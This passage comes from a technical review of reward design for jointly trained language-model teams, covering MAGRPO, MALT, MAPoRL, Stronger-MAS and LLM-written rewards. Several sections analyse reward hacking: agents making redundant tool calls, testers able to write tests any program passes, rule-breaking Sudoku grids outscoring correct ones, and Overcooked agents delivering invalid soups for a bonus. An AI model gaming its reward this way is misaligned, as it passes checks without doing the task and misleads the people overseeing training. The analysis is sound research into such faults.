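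Subramaniam and colleagues used these debates to train two groups of models, all copies of the same base model. Each generator, which writes first answers, learns from its own first answers that match the final vote. Each critic, which revises answers in later rounds, learns from debates in which its last answer matches the vote. The critic's training set gives weight $w$ to debates in which its first answer disagreed with the final vote, and $1-w$ to those in which it agreed.

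Keeping or dropping an example has much the same effect on training as a reward of 1 or 0 with no baseline. In these terms, both roles are rewarded for nearly the same thing, agreement with the team's final answer, and $w$ is the main number a designer has to choose for a role. Because the method doesn't use the correct answers, an agent's example is dropped when it is the only one to find the right answer. For the same reason, if three agents make the same mistake, they all learn to repeat it.

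Subramaniam and colleagues trained the models on separate data to keep them different from one another, because a single model that learns repeatedly from its own answers settles into a narrow range of responses. They added critics because generators alone have no feedback on their outputs, and they included the corrected debates in the critics' training data to teach them to repair early mistakes.

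With 500 training questions, this method raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics from 45.6% to 58.8% after one round of fine-tuning and to 66.0% after five. When a single model was fine-tuned instead, accuracy stopped improving after the first round and then fell. The evidence that the critics help is less consistent. Removing them lowered accuracy on the same benchmark by almost 10 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but by only 2.2 points, about one standard error, for Phi-3.

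### A shared score with penalties for each role

The retrieval system comes closest to what the MAGRPO paper criticises. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three agents to answer questions using passages from Wikipedia. A query rewriter splits the question into sub-questions, and a fixed search component fetches documents for each. A selector picks the useful documents, and a generator writes the answer. All three agents are the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different prompts.

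All agents share a reward $R_{\text{shared}}$, the F1 score of the final answer, which measures its overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Each role also has its own penalty $P_i$, so agent $i$ learns from $R_i = R_{\text{shared}} + P_i$.

| Role | Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | Writes more than four sub-questions | −0.5 |
| Selector | Lists a document twice or breaks the output format | −1 |
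| Generator | Writes an answer above a length limit | −0.5 |

This is a mixed reward. Chen and colleagues say they added the penalties to stabilise training and speed up convergence, and they name the fault each one discourages. They also note that the penalties are usually zero, so the three agents usually have identical rewards.

They do not explain the sizes of the penalties, which matter because the F1 score cannot exceed 1. If the selector lists one document twice and the team then answers perfectly, the selector earns 0, the same as if it had made no formatting errors and the team's answer had scored 0. The query rewriter benefits from adding a fifth sub-question only if this raises the F1 score by more than 0.5, so it will learn to avoid doing so even on questions where it would help a good deal.

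The penalties can thus lead an agent away from the best answer, but they create little conflict between agents. If each agent's faults depend only on its own behaviour, the rewards form a potential game in which $\Phi$ is the expected F1 score plus all three expected penalties. This no longer holds when one agent causes another's fault. For example, a selector might pass on so much material that the generator writes too long an answer, and only the generator would be penalised.

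Chen and colleagues also make an argument similar to the MAGRPO paper's. They object that designers usually train each part of a retrieval system for a separate objective, which may not match the quality of the answer. For instance, a search component may learn to find documents that people have labelled as relevant, but relevant documents do not always lead to accurate answers. Chen and colleagues use a shared F1 score to address this, so their paper is an odd example of the practice that Liu and colleagues oppose.

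The trained system reached an F1 score of 48.3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents. That was 1.8 percentage points above the best earlier method that Chen and colleagues re-ran, and the margins on two other question sets were 1.9 and 2.7. Reinforcement learning added between 1.9 and 3.6 points over supervised fine-tuning alone. Training all three agents together also worked better than leaving any one out. These tests removed agents but kept the penalties, so they do not show how much the penalties helped.

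### Role labels worked out from the final answer

A designer can also give each role its own training signal without writing a rule for that role. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator to draft an answer, a verifier to criticise the draft and a refiner to write the final version. The three start as copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then train separately.

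In the system built by Motwani and colleagues, the only reward is whether the refiner's final answer is correct. They sampled a tree of attempts to turn this reward into a signal for every role. For each question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes three final answers from each critique, for a total of 27 final answers. A final answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average of its three answers' values, and a draft's value is the average of its three critiques' values.

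Suppose three critiques of one draft lead to three, two and zero correct answers out of three. The critiques' values are 1, 0.67 and 0, and the draft's value is their average, 0.56. The method labels anything above 0.5 as good, so the draft and the first two critiques become good examples and the third critique a bad one. A draft with a wrong answer can still be labeled good if the other agents usually correct it.

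All three models first learn to imitate their good examples. The verifier and the refiner are then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. Each pair consists of two critiques of the same draft or two final answers from the same critique. Because both outputs share an input, an agent is not penalised when that input is poor, and the averaging reduces noise from later steps. In the coder and tester example, this would protect the coder from most of the harm an unlucky tester can do.

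Motwani and colleagues give three reasons for the design: labelled data for specific roles is scarce, rewarding only the final answer makes credit assignment hard, and a draft's usefulness depends on what later agents can do with it. The design requires a lot of computation, since $n$ samples at each stage produce $n^3$ final answers. Small samples also produce wrong labels. A critique that leads to a correct answer 40% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so in at least two of three attempts, and so of being labelled good. The labels also depend on how the untrained verifier and refiner respond, so they may go out of date as those agents learn.

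On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 49.5% for a single untrained model to 57.25% for the trained team. Much of that gain comes from using three models and voting over three runs. The untrained team with the same voting scored 53.5%, so training accounts for about 3.75 of the 7.75 points. Without voting, the trained team scored 52.25% and the untrained one 51.75%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training only on imitating good examples gave 53.75% with voting, which suggests that most of the benefit of training came from the comparisons with bad examples. Replacing any one trained agent with an untrained one lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

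### MAPoRL: rewards for influencing other agents

The agents in *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) have no separate roles. They all answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, and a majority vote decides the result. Park, Han and colleagues wanted each agent to learn from its effect on the others as well as from its own answer, and they used a simplified game to explain why.

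In each turn of the game, every agent either collaborates, by offering an exploratory idea or part of a solution, or works independently with a conventional approach. For question $q$, collaborating earns $R_{\text{col}}(q)$ and independent work earns $R_{\text{ind}}(q)$, which is higher because a conventional approach is more likely to give a correct answer straight away. Each question also has a collaboration threshold $C(q)$. Once the agents have collaborated $C(q)$ times in total, they can combine their ideas, and each receives $R_{\text{syn}}(q) = 1$.

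Park and colleagues analyse the case of two turns. If the partner collaborates with probability $\pi(q)$, an agent does best to collaborate when

$$\left(R_{\text{syn}}(q) - R_{\text{ind}}(q)\right)\pi(q) \ge R_{\text{ind}}(q) - R_{\text{col}}(q)$$

The left side is the expected gain in the second turn, and the right side is what the agent gives up in the first. If collaborating earns 0.45 and independent work earns 0.6, the partner must collaborate at least 37.5% of the time for collaboration to be worthwhile. An agent that trains with a partner that collaborates less often, such as a model that is not learning, will learn to work independently.

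This condition applies to a game in which both agents must collaborate in the first turn, for which Park and colleagues give a threshold of 1. If a single contribution were enough, $1 - \pi(q)$ would replace $\pi(q)$, and an agent with a helpful partner would have a reason to stop collaborating and free-ride.

Their second result concerns two agents that train together, each maximising its own total reward. They state that the agents will collaborate if $R_{\text{syn}}$ is high enough. Because $R_{\text{col}}$ is below $R_{\text{ind}}$, the published condition simplifies to

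$$R_{\text{syn}}(q) > 2R_{\text{ind}}(q) - R_{\text{col}}(q)$$

With the numbers above, $R_{\text{syn}}$ must exceed 0.75, the level at which mutual collaboration becomes an equilibrium when both agents have to contribute. But working independently remains an equilibrium too, as in the helping game. If both agents begin by collaborating less than 37.5% of the time, each has a reason to collaborate even less, and training them together will not correct this. Park and colleagues conclude that designers should add incentives that make successful collaboration more valuable.

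#### Training together and apart

Park and colleagues extended the game to 10 and 20 turns to compare joint and separate training. They optimised one agent against a fixed partner that collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, and the agent tended to avoid collaborating. They then calculated an equilibrium for two agents that adapt to each other, and these agents collaborated much more.

They attribute the difference to the fixed partner's inability to respond. Free-riding may also be a cause, because the threshold counts everyone's contributions and a partner that keeps collaborating for 20 turns may reach it with little help.

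Park and colleagues' claim that training models individually is not enough rests mostly on a toy game that involved no language models. Their main experiments compared jointly trained models with untrained and supervised fine-tuned ones, but not with a model trained by reinforcement learning alongside a fixed partner.

For comparison, Park and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on the best tenth of 12,800 debates between untrained models. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, fell by about 11 percentage points in both the second and third turns. They point out that Subramaniam and colleagues had succeeded with supervised fine-tuning by generating better examples and repeating the process, so the failure may be due to this particular training procedure.

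#### What the agents learn from

In MAPoRL, a verifier scores every answer. It is a separate model that estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Let $v_{t,a}$ be the score of agent $a$'s answer in turn $t$, and $\bar v_t$ the average score of all agents' answers in that turn. The main reward for an answer is the expected value of

$$\frac{v_{t,a} + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}$$

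where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns. An agent therefore earns something for a poor answer that leads the group to better ones. With three turns and $\gamma = 1$, the agent's own current score makes up a third of the reward in the first turn, half in the second and all of it in the last. The reward is mixed at first and becomes purely individual at the end. Every agent has the same formula, so the reward is not role-specific.

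Park and colleagues then added bonuses and penalties for changes between turns.

| What changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer, when the majority was right | $+\alpha_1$ | $-\alpha_1$ |
| The agent's answer, when the majority was wrong | $+\alpha_0$ | $-\alpha_0$ |
| The majority's answer, when the agent was right | $+\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ |
| The majority's answer, when the agent was wrong | $+\beta_0$ | $-\beta_0$ |

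The $\alpha_1$ term is meant to encourage agents to accept correct arguments, and $\alpha_0$ to encourage them to take something useful from wrong ones. The $\beta_1$ term is meant to reward persuading others of a correct answer, and $\beta_0$ to reward wrong answers that contain helpful ideas.

The last of these can go wrong, because the formula gives the bonus whether or not the wrong answer helped. Suppose most agents are wrong in one turn and right in the next. With $\beta_0 = 2$ and $\beta_1 = 0$, an agent that was wrong along with them earns a bonus of 2, while an agent that was right from the start, and may have persuaded the rest, earns none. Setting $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ equal would remove this difference.

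Park and colleagues tested the terms one at a time in two-turn debates. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 had the clearest effect. The share of cases in which an agent abandoned a correct answer despite a correct majority fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. $\alpha_0$ had a negligible effect. They report that $\beta_0$ helped and $\beta_1$ did not, but the summary columns in their results appear to be swapped, judging by the rates beside them, so it is unclear which of the two terms helped. Those summary figures all changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. In three-turn debates, switching on all four terms together improved accuracy only modestly.

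The main reward seems to have mattered more. To test whether agents had learned to collaborate in general, Park and colleagues trained a small Phi-3 model on a language task, judging whether one statement follows from another, and then tested three copies on the maths benchmark GSM8K. The trained agents improved from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Agents trained on maths rose from 48.2% to 50.7% on the language task, while untrained ones fell to 46.8%.

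The first-turn scores match because training began with the second turn. Models trained on a task also did no better than the untrained model when they answered that task's questions on their own, so the gains probably came from better use of other agents' answers.

MAPoRL illustrates the drawbacks of separate rewards better than any of the four works that the MAGRPO paper cites. It needs a trained verifier, a discount factor and four incentive values, at least one of which can reward the wrong behaviour. But the MAPoRL paper explains each term, so it does not support the complaint about missing reasons.

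### Reward types in a larger collection

Liu and colleagues write that earlier fine-tuning methods "typically employ" individual or role-conditioned rewards. The full tally from Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, divides rewards into eight families and allows a rough comparison with this claim.

| Reward family | Works |
|---|---|
| Hybrid (combines several types) | 15 |
| Shared | 10 |
| Orchestration (how well the system divides and combines work) | 7 |
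| Verifier (a checker's judgement) | 6 |
| Individual | 4 |
| Debate | 4 |
| Role-specific | 3 |
| Process (intermediate steps) | 2 |
| No applicable reward | 33 |

Of the 51 works with a classifiable reward, 7 use purely individual or purely role-specific rewards. Many hybrid rewards may also include individual or role-specific terms, as the retrieval system's does, so the share of works that use them could be much larger. Zhang also recorded the level at which each work assigns its training signal. Even designers who assign it by role often combine the role's score with something else. Of the ten works that do so by role, four have hybrid rewards, three have purely role-specific ones, two rely on a verifier and one uses an orchestration reward.

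The collection does not cover all published work. Zhang assigned the tags by reading each work and did not measure whether a second reader would agree. Of the 84 entries, 33 have no reward, many because they are benchmarks or older work on other kinds of agents.

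## The work of writing a reward for every role

In the MAGRPO paper, Liu and colleagues also object that individual rewards "require complex reward designs for each agent". Few papers publish enough detail to check this, but an appendix to *Stronger-MAS* lists the rewards for almost every role that Zhao and colleagues trained with AT-GRPO, their version of GRPO for teams. The roles cover maths, programming and three grid puzzles: Sudoku, Plan-Path (finding a route around obstacles) and Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares).

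### The formulas, role by role

Every role's own reward has the same form:

$$r_i^{\text{loc}} = m_i \sum_{\ell} c_\ell^i\, s_\ell^i, \qquad \sum_{\ell} c_\ell^i = 1$$

Each $s_\ell^i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one aspect of the agent's output, and $c_\ell^i$ is its weight. The mask $m_i$ is 1 when the information needed for scoring is available and 0 when it isn't. The team's score is then added with weight $\alpha = 1$.

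The coder earns 0.10 if its program compiles and another 0.10 if it runs on a small sample of the trusted tests without crashing or timing out. The remaining 0.80 is multiplied by the share of trusted tests that the program passes. A program that compiles, runs and passes half the tests therefore earns 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.60.

The tester earns 0.20 for tests that run, give the same result every time and follow the input and output format. The share of its tests that the trusted solution passes has a weight of 0.80, as does a score from mutation analysis, in which a tool plants small faults in a program and counts how many of the faulty versions the tests catch. The mutation score reaches its maximum when the tests catch 60% of the faulty versions. It addresses the problem noted in the background section, that the trusted solution also passes useless tests.

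These three weights add up to 1.80, although the general formula requires 1. The main text mentions only the trusted solution's pass rate, so the mutation term may be a leftover from another version, or the two weights of 0.80 may have been meant to share a single 0.80. The choice changes what the tester learns:

| Reading of the weights | Correct test that catches 60% of faults | Correct test that catches none |
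|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Without the mutation term | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 split equally between the two terms | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Leaving out the mutation term would bring that weakness back. The printed weights also risk rewarding incorrect tests. A test with a wrong expected answer can fail every program, faulty or not. Unless the mutation tool first discards tests that the trusted solution fails, such a test counts as catching every fault and receives 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.0, the same reward as a correct but weak test.

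The team's score probably can't make up for a mistake here. AT-GRPO compares several candidate tests written from the same prompt, and a test can't affect the program until the next turn. If the team's score is the program's pass rate on trusted tests, every candidate gets the same team score, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The appendix, however, refers to "the active test suite" instead of the trusted tests. If that suite included the tester's own tests, the tester could raise the team's score by writing tests that any program passes.

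The six puzzle roles all have weights of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80:

| Task and role | First 0.10 | Second 0.10 | Main term, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, reasoner | Valid format | No duplicates in a row, column or block | Share of the grid's cells newly filled |
| Sudoku, tool user | Valid format and values | Edits run without errors | Every edit obeys the rules |
| Plan-Path, planner | Valid move symbol | Next cell is free and on the map | Move lies on a shortest path |
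| Plan-Path, tool user | Readable list of moves | No invalid move | Distance to the goal does not grow |
| Sokoban, planner | Valid move symbol | Legal step or push | Move avoids corner deadlocks |
| Sokoban, tool user | Readable list of moves | No illegal push or collision | Boxes get no further from the goals |

(A corner deadlock is a box stuck in a corner that isn't one of the marked squares, from which no push can free it.)

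In maths, the reasoner earns 0.20 for the right format and 0.80 for an answer that matches the reference to within one part in a million. A third term, for tool use, has zero weight. The other maths agent, which writes Python, has no printed formula.

### Counting the decisions

| Task | Roles with a formula | Score terms in use | Weights | Named thresholds | Masks | Outside material for the role rewards |
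|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 of 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Reference answers, answer parser |
| Programming | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Trusted tests, trusted solutions, mutation tool |
| Sudoku | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Rule checker |
| Plan-Path | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Map, shortest-path solver |
| Sokoban | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Move simulator, deadlock rules |
| Total | 9 of 10 | 26 | 27 | 2 | 9 | |

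There are also five formulas for the team's score, one per task, and the weight $\alpha$.

Writing these rewards took less thought than the totals suggest. Seven of the nine roles use the same weights of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the other two also give 0.80 to their main term. Zhao and colleagues don't explain these weights, which fits the complaint that designers rarely justify such rewards. Most of the smaller terms check only that the output has the right format or that an action is legal. Most of the design work was finding one main measure of quality for each role, or two for the tester.

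The outside material a role's reward needs can be harder to get than the formula is to write. The planner's reward in Plan-Path depends on a shortest-path solver that computes the best move. Such a solver is easy to write for a 10 × 10 grid, but nobody has an equivalent for a planner that breaks a research question into parts.

### What a careful check turns up

A short formula can still reward the wrong thing. In a 4 × 4 Sudoku with ten empty cells, a reasoner that fills all ten with numbers that break the rules earns 0.10 for format, nothing for legality and 0.80 × 10/16 = 0.50 for progress, a total of 0.60. A reasoner that fills five cells correctly and stops earns 0.10 for format, 0.10 for legality and 0.25 for progress, a total of 0.45. Neither earns the team's reward, because neither solves the puzzle, so the rule-breaking attempt scores higher.

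The tool user in Plan-Path can earn the full reward without getting closer to the goal. If the cell above it is free, the list "up, down" is readable, contains no invalid move and leaves the distance to the goal unchanged, so it earns 1.0. The appendix calls the negative of this distance "the potential used in shaping", but the agent receives a fixed amount whenever the potential doesn't fall, rather than the change in potential. The guarantee that Urgun and Gungor cite for potential-based bonuses therefore doesn't apply.

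Neither fault seems to have done much harm. In both tasks, a complete solution still earns the most because it also earns the team's reward, and the trained teams solved nearly all the test puzzles. But a designer can't know in advance that a fault will do little harm, and finding such faults means working through every formula with examples of bad behaviour.

### How the work grows

Suppose a designer has $T$ tasks with $n$ roles each, and gives each role $m$ score terms. A role then needs $m$ terms, $m - 1$ free weights (the last follows because they sum to 1) and a mask, or $2m$ decisions in all. With one formula per task for the team's score, the total is

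$$T(2mn + 1)$$

With five tasks, two roles and three terms, there are 65 decisions. The formula for the Python-writing agent is missing, which reduces the count to 59, not including $\alpha$ and the two thresholds. A sixth task would add 13 decisions, and a third role in each of the five tasks would add 30. Purely shared rewards would need only the five team formulas, regardless of the number of roles.

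This count leaves out debugging, the retuning that may follow when a designer changes one role and its teammates' rewards no longer suit the new division of work, and audits for gaming. Each role's reward can affect how every other role behaves, so there are $n(n-1)$ such influences to consider, or 2 in a team of two and 20 in a team of five. Zhang lists some ways agents exploit additional reward terms. Agents rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant ones, and agents whose messages are scored by a judge write longer ones.

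No published study appears to have measured how many hours people spend on this work. Counting terms and weights shows how the task grows, but not how long the nine formulas took to write.

Counting each team formula as a single decision also favours the shared reward. This is fair for Sudoku, where the formula only checks whether the grid is solved, but much less fair for the rewards that Liu and colleagues wrote for MAGRPO.

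### The joint reward in MAGRPO

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two writing tasks. In one, an agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post while its partner writes a detailed one. In the other, the agents expand the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction, with one covering the background and the other the method. Both agents receive the same reward, a weighted sum of scores for structure, style and coherence:

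| Measure | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Second text's length relative to the first | Full marks from 1.6 to 3.2, partial from 1.1 to 5.0 | Full marks from 1.0 to 1.3, partial from 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Second text's number of distinct words relative to the first | Full marks from 2.0, partial from 1.3 | Full marks from 0.7 to 1.3, partial from 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Shared vocabulary, as a fraction of all distinct words in both texts | Full marks from 0.03 | Full marks from 0.23 |
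| Transition words from $n$ of 12 categories | $\min(0.6\log(n+1), 1)$ | $\min(0.4\log(n+1), 1)$ |

This specification contains 18 hand-chosen constants for two tasks, along with 12 categories of transition words and the weights of the sum, which the paper doesn't print. It also has a misprint. For summaries, a ratio of distinct words between 1.3 and 2.0 earns partial marks under one clause and nothing under the next. The lower limit was presumably meant to be 1.3.

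None of these measures compares the text with its source. Two summaries of the wrong post could get the maximum score if they had suitable lengths, enough words in common and enough transition words. If the logarithms are natural, a summary gets the maximum for coherence by using transition words such as "however" and "for example" from any five categories, while an introduction needs words from all twelve. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are simple approximations and say other measures or a trained reward model could replace them.

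The measures also assign roles. A reward that requires the second text to be about twice as long as the first encourages one agent to be brief and the other to elaborate, even though both receive the same score. Separate rewards for this task could use much the same components: an upper limit on length for the first agent, a lower limit for the second, and some measure of overlap. With a shared reward, the designer does not have to decide which agent to penalize when the ratio is wrong, but still has to choose the thresholds.

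The programming reward depends less on arbitrary numbers. One agent writes a helper function, the other writes the main function, and the reward has four levels:

1. Both functions exist and return something.
2. The combined code has no syntax errors.
3. The code passes unit tests, with marks in proportion to the share it passes.
4. The main function calls the helper, with extra marks if it does more than wrap it.

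Scoring stops if the main function is missing, if there is a syntax error or if the code passes no tests.

The last level rewards how the agents work rather than the result, so a main function that passes every test alone earns less than an equally correct one that uses the helper. Liu and colleagues found that some problems in their original dataset, such as returning the length of a string, were not worth dividing. These problems pushed the agents towards empty cooperation, in which the main function merely wrapped the helper, and made training unstable. They therefore built a new dataset of problems that could be divided, which meant that the shared reward also required extra work.

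### What sharing removes

*MAS-OPD* (2026), a paper on another way of training teams, uses MAGRPO as a baseline by keeping the environment's team reward and deleting each role's local reward. Doing the same for the five *Stronger-MAS* tasks above would remove all nine role formulas and $\alpha$. The designer would no longer need the mutation tool, the shortest-path solver or the deadlock rules, but would still need the reference answers, the trusted tests and a way to check a finished puzzle.

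How much work a joint reward saves depends mainly on whether a program can already check the final result. If it can, role rewards are extra work, and Liu and colleagues have a good case that a joint reward avoids "intricate reward engineering". If it can't, as in their writing tasks, much of the engineering goes into defining a good joint result by hand.

Even a reliable check may not be enough if success is too rare to learn from, as in the Overcooked experiment described earlier. When the team shares bonuses for intermediate steps, someone still has to decide which steps deserve a bonus and how large it should be.

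### Setting the weights

Mixed rewards also require balancing the parts. In his May 2026 survey, Zhang reports that every mixed weighting he collected was tuned by hand. He found no method that adjusted the weights during training according to how much each part varied or how strongly it affected the updates. Such methods exist for training one model on several tasks at once, and he suggests adapting them.

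"Hand-tuned" may overstate how much tuning was done in some cases, since Zhao and colleagues left $\alpha$ untuned. Trying three values for each of the 18 free weights in their role formulas would mean testing $3^{18}$, or about 387 million, combinations. Designers instead settle for plausible values, so nobody knows how much better others would have done.

Zhang also suggests that elaborate rewards may backfire by giving agents more to exploit. He observes that methods with many reward terms tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few, but he calls this a hypothesis because the baselines and tasks differ. The pattern is weak evidence about hand-written terms, because one of his examples of an elaborate reward is MALT, which derives every role's training labels from the correctness of the final answer.

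### Language models that write the rewards

If the main difficulty is the work of specifying rewards, a language model might do it. Amato describes LAMARL, a system for robot teams in which a language model receives a description of the task and a set of basic functions. The model works out the constraints, skills and sub-goals, then writes a reward function and an initial policy.

Wei, Shan and Li (2025), in *LERO*, had a language model write mixed rewards for agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks. Each agent's reward is

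$$R_i = \alpha_i R_{\text{local}} + (1 - \alpha_i) R_{\text{global}}$$

The system trains agents with several candidate rewards, keeps the best and asks the language model to combine and vary them. With one learning algorithm, the share of landmarks covered rose from 0.24 to 0.747, but the reward accounts for only part of that gain because the language model also rewrote what the agents could observe. In a separate test that changed only the reward, without repeated selection, coverage with the same algorithm rose by 33.3%. Across two tasks and three algorithms, changing only the reward improved results by up to 35.2%, but it produced no gain in one case and a decline in another.

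The model's change was also modest. The original reward was based on distance to the landmarks, and the model added a bonus of 10 for coming within 0.1 units of one. Wei and colleagues use the same radius to decide whether a landmark is covered, so a person who knew how the team would be evaluated could also have written the bonus.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) gives the language models less freedom but lets them change a bonus's weights during training, which Zhang had found no one doing. People define the bonus's six components, such as exploring the map or being ready to collect food together. One language model diagnoses what is going wrong, and another proposes new weights for the components. The system tests each proposal in a short training run and adopts it only if it works better than keeping the current weights.

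They tested this with two learning algorithms on five versions of a game in which agents collect food together. The method had the highest average return in nine of the ten combinations of algorithm and game version. In the hardest version, its average with one algorithm was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for a fixed hand-designed bonus and 0.42 for the task reward alone. With the other algorithm, its average was only 0.04, compared with 0.03 for both alternatives.

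The search used much more computation than the final training run. In the standard setting, the final policy trains for 2.05 million steps. Before and during that run, the system makes a diagnostic run of the same length, tries six initial candidates for 850,000 steps each and runs 14 validation branches of 300,000 steps each. These add up to about 11 million steps, a small part of which becomes the final run. The agents that learned from the task reward alone trained for only 2.05 million steps. Wu and colleagues matched the length of the final run but not the total computation, so some of the advantage may come from the extra trials.

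#### Repairing a faulty reward

Urgun and Gungor's test is the most informative because they traced why a reward failed and what fixed it. In Overcooked, the built-in reward gives 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one that no customer ordered. When that bonus went to the chef who picked up the soup, the trained agents delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them invalid. Of these, 386 contained one onion instead of the required three.

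GPT-6.1 Sol received the reward program and measurements from replays of recorded situations, which compared the reward for a useful or useless action with the reward for standing still. The model first penalised the invalid soups, which stopped the cheating but left the team with a return of 0. It then shared the credit for placing ingredients between the two chefs, and the return rose to 110.7 in that development run. After further changes, including credit for the supplier when its partner collected a valid soup, the return reached 128.7.

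The final rewards did less well on new random seeds, but still had the highest average in all three tasks:

| Reward | Overcooked, chefs separated by a counter | Overcooked, separate kitchens | Food collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model without the measurements | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with the measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

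Some of these differences are uncertain because each reward had only five training runs. In the layout with the counter, the 95% interval for the advantage over the hand-written reward runs from −8.8 to 50.3. In food collection, the hand-written reward finished slightly below the task reward alone, so writing a reward by hand doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Urgun and Gungor also compared shared and individual credit on the repaired reward, as they had on the hand-written one. When an ingredient went into the pot, the cook had received 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. They gave all 6 to the cook, which left the team's total unchanged. The mean return fell by 67.7, to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. A language model that writes separate rewards can therefore get every amount right and still ruin the team's performance by rewarding the wrong agent.

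People also had to build the measurements for each task, deciding which cooking actions counted as useful and how to measure progress towards a common target in the food game. Like choosing weights, this requires knowing what each agent ought to be doing.

#### From small games to language-model teams

The agents in the *LERO*, *LLM-ALSO* and Overcooked experiments were small game-playing policies, not language models. Urgun and Gungor's agents were networks with two layers of 128 units, small enough to make it practical for the search to use up to six full training runs' worth of experience for each task. Zhao and colleagues used eight H100s, high-end chips for AI training, for each run with their language-model teams. Searching for a reward in the same way would take several times as much computation.

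The replayed measurements could take less compute to apply elsewhere, because they compare the rewards for two actions without training anything. Applying them to the formulas in *Stronger-MAS* could show, before training, that a rule-breaking Sudoku grid scores higher than a correct but unfinished one, but only if someone thought to compare the two.

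## Experiments that train a whole team on one shared reward

Liu and colleagues support their case for a joint reward with experiments in which they used MAGRPO to train two small models to write or program together, and the teams improved a great deal. But researchers who trained other teams on a single outcome reward have reported agents that stop contributing, unstable updates, and teams that do worse than a model trained alone.

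### How MAGRPO updates the models

1. The algorithm picks a task and gives each of the $n$ models its own prompt.
2. Each model writes $G$ responses. The first response from every model makes up the first joint attempt, the second response from every model makes up the second, and so on. This gives $G$ joint attempts, not every possible combination.
3. The reward program gives each joint attempt one score. In a multi-turn task, the models then receive feedback and respond again.
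4. For each attempt $g$ and turn $t$, the algorithm adds up the scores from that turn to the last: $R_t^{(g)} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)}$.
5. It subtracts the group's mean to get one advantage for the joint attempt, $\hat A_t^{(g)}$.
6. It updates each model separately, using that advantage for all of them.

In the last step, model $i$ adjusts its weights $\theta_i$ to increase

$$J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat A_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\!\left(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\right)\right]$$

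Here $a_{i,t}^{(g)}$ is the model's own response and $h_{i,t}^{(g)}$ is everything it has seen and written so far. Liu and colleagues call the advantage centralized because it comes from the joint result. After training, each model needs only its own prompt and history. Liu and colleagues leave out two of GRPO's usual safeguards, the clipping that limits how far one update can move the model and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

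Amato, one of the method's inventors, describes it as an older algorithm, the decentralized policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues, with the group's average as the baseline.

That baseline is less precise after the first turn, because the attempts in a group no longer start from the same point. Suppose one attempt scores 0.8 in the first turn and 0.9 in the second, while another scores 0.2 and then 0.6. The second-turn scores average 0.75, so the weaker attempt's revision has an advantage of −0.15. The update makes this revision less likely even though it raised the score by 0.4. Such errors cancel out over many attempts, but they add to the noise that teammates already cause. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem in *Stronger-MAS* by comparing several candidates written from the same prompt.

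### Results in writing and programming

For the writing tasks, Liu and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and compared them with untrained alternatives. The return is the total reward as a percentage of the maximum. Structure is the part of the reward that depends on the two texts' relative length and vocabulary.

| Method | Summaries: structure | Summaries: return | Introductions: structure | Introductions: return |
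|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model, 4 billion parameters | 43.8 | 36.7 | 51.2 | 44.9 |
| Two untrained models, working in parallel | 25.9 | 23.2 | 71.5 | 59.6 |
| Two untrained models, one after the other | 33.5 | 21.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Two untrained models, with one round of discussion | 35.9 | 22.3 | 84.6 | 76.6 |
| Two models trained with MAGRPO | 98.7 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement in the summaries came from structure. The prompts do not state the length ratio that earns a full score, so untrained models could only hit it by luck, while the trained agents could learn it. On introductions, where two similar models tend to write texts of similar length anyway, the untrained pair working in sequence scored within 5.4 points of the trained pair. The trained pair took 2.1 seconds per response, about half the 4.3 seconds of the untrained pair, because its members write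 at the same time.

During training on summaries, the agents' styles diverged for about 100 steps while the other scores rose, then converged again. So training on a shared reward can temporarily lower one part of the reward to raise another.

The programming experiment used two Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion parameters each, and the agent writing the main function could not see its partner's helper function. These are the results on CoopHumanEval, the set of divisible problems that Liu and colleagues assembled:

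| Method | Tests passed (%) | Cooperation score (%) | Seconds per response |
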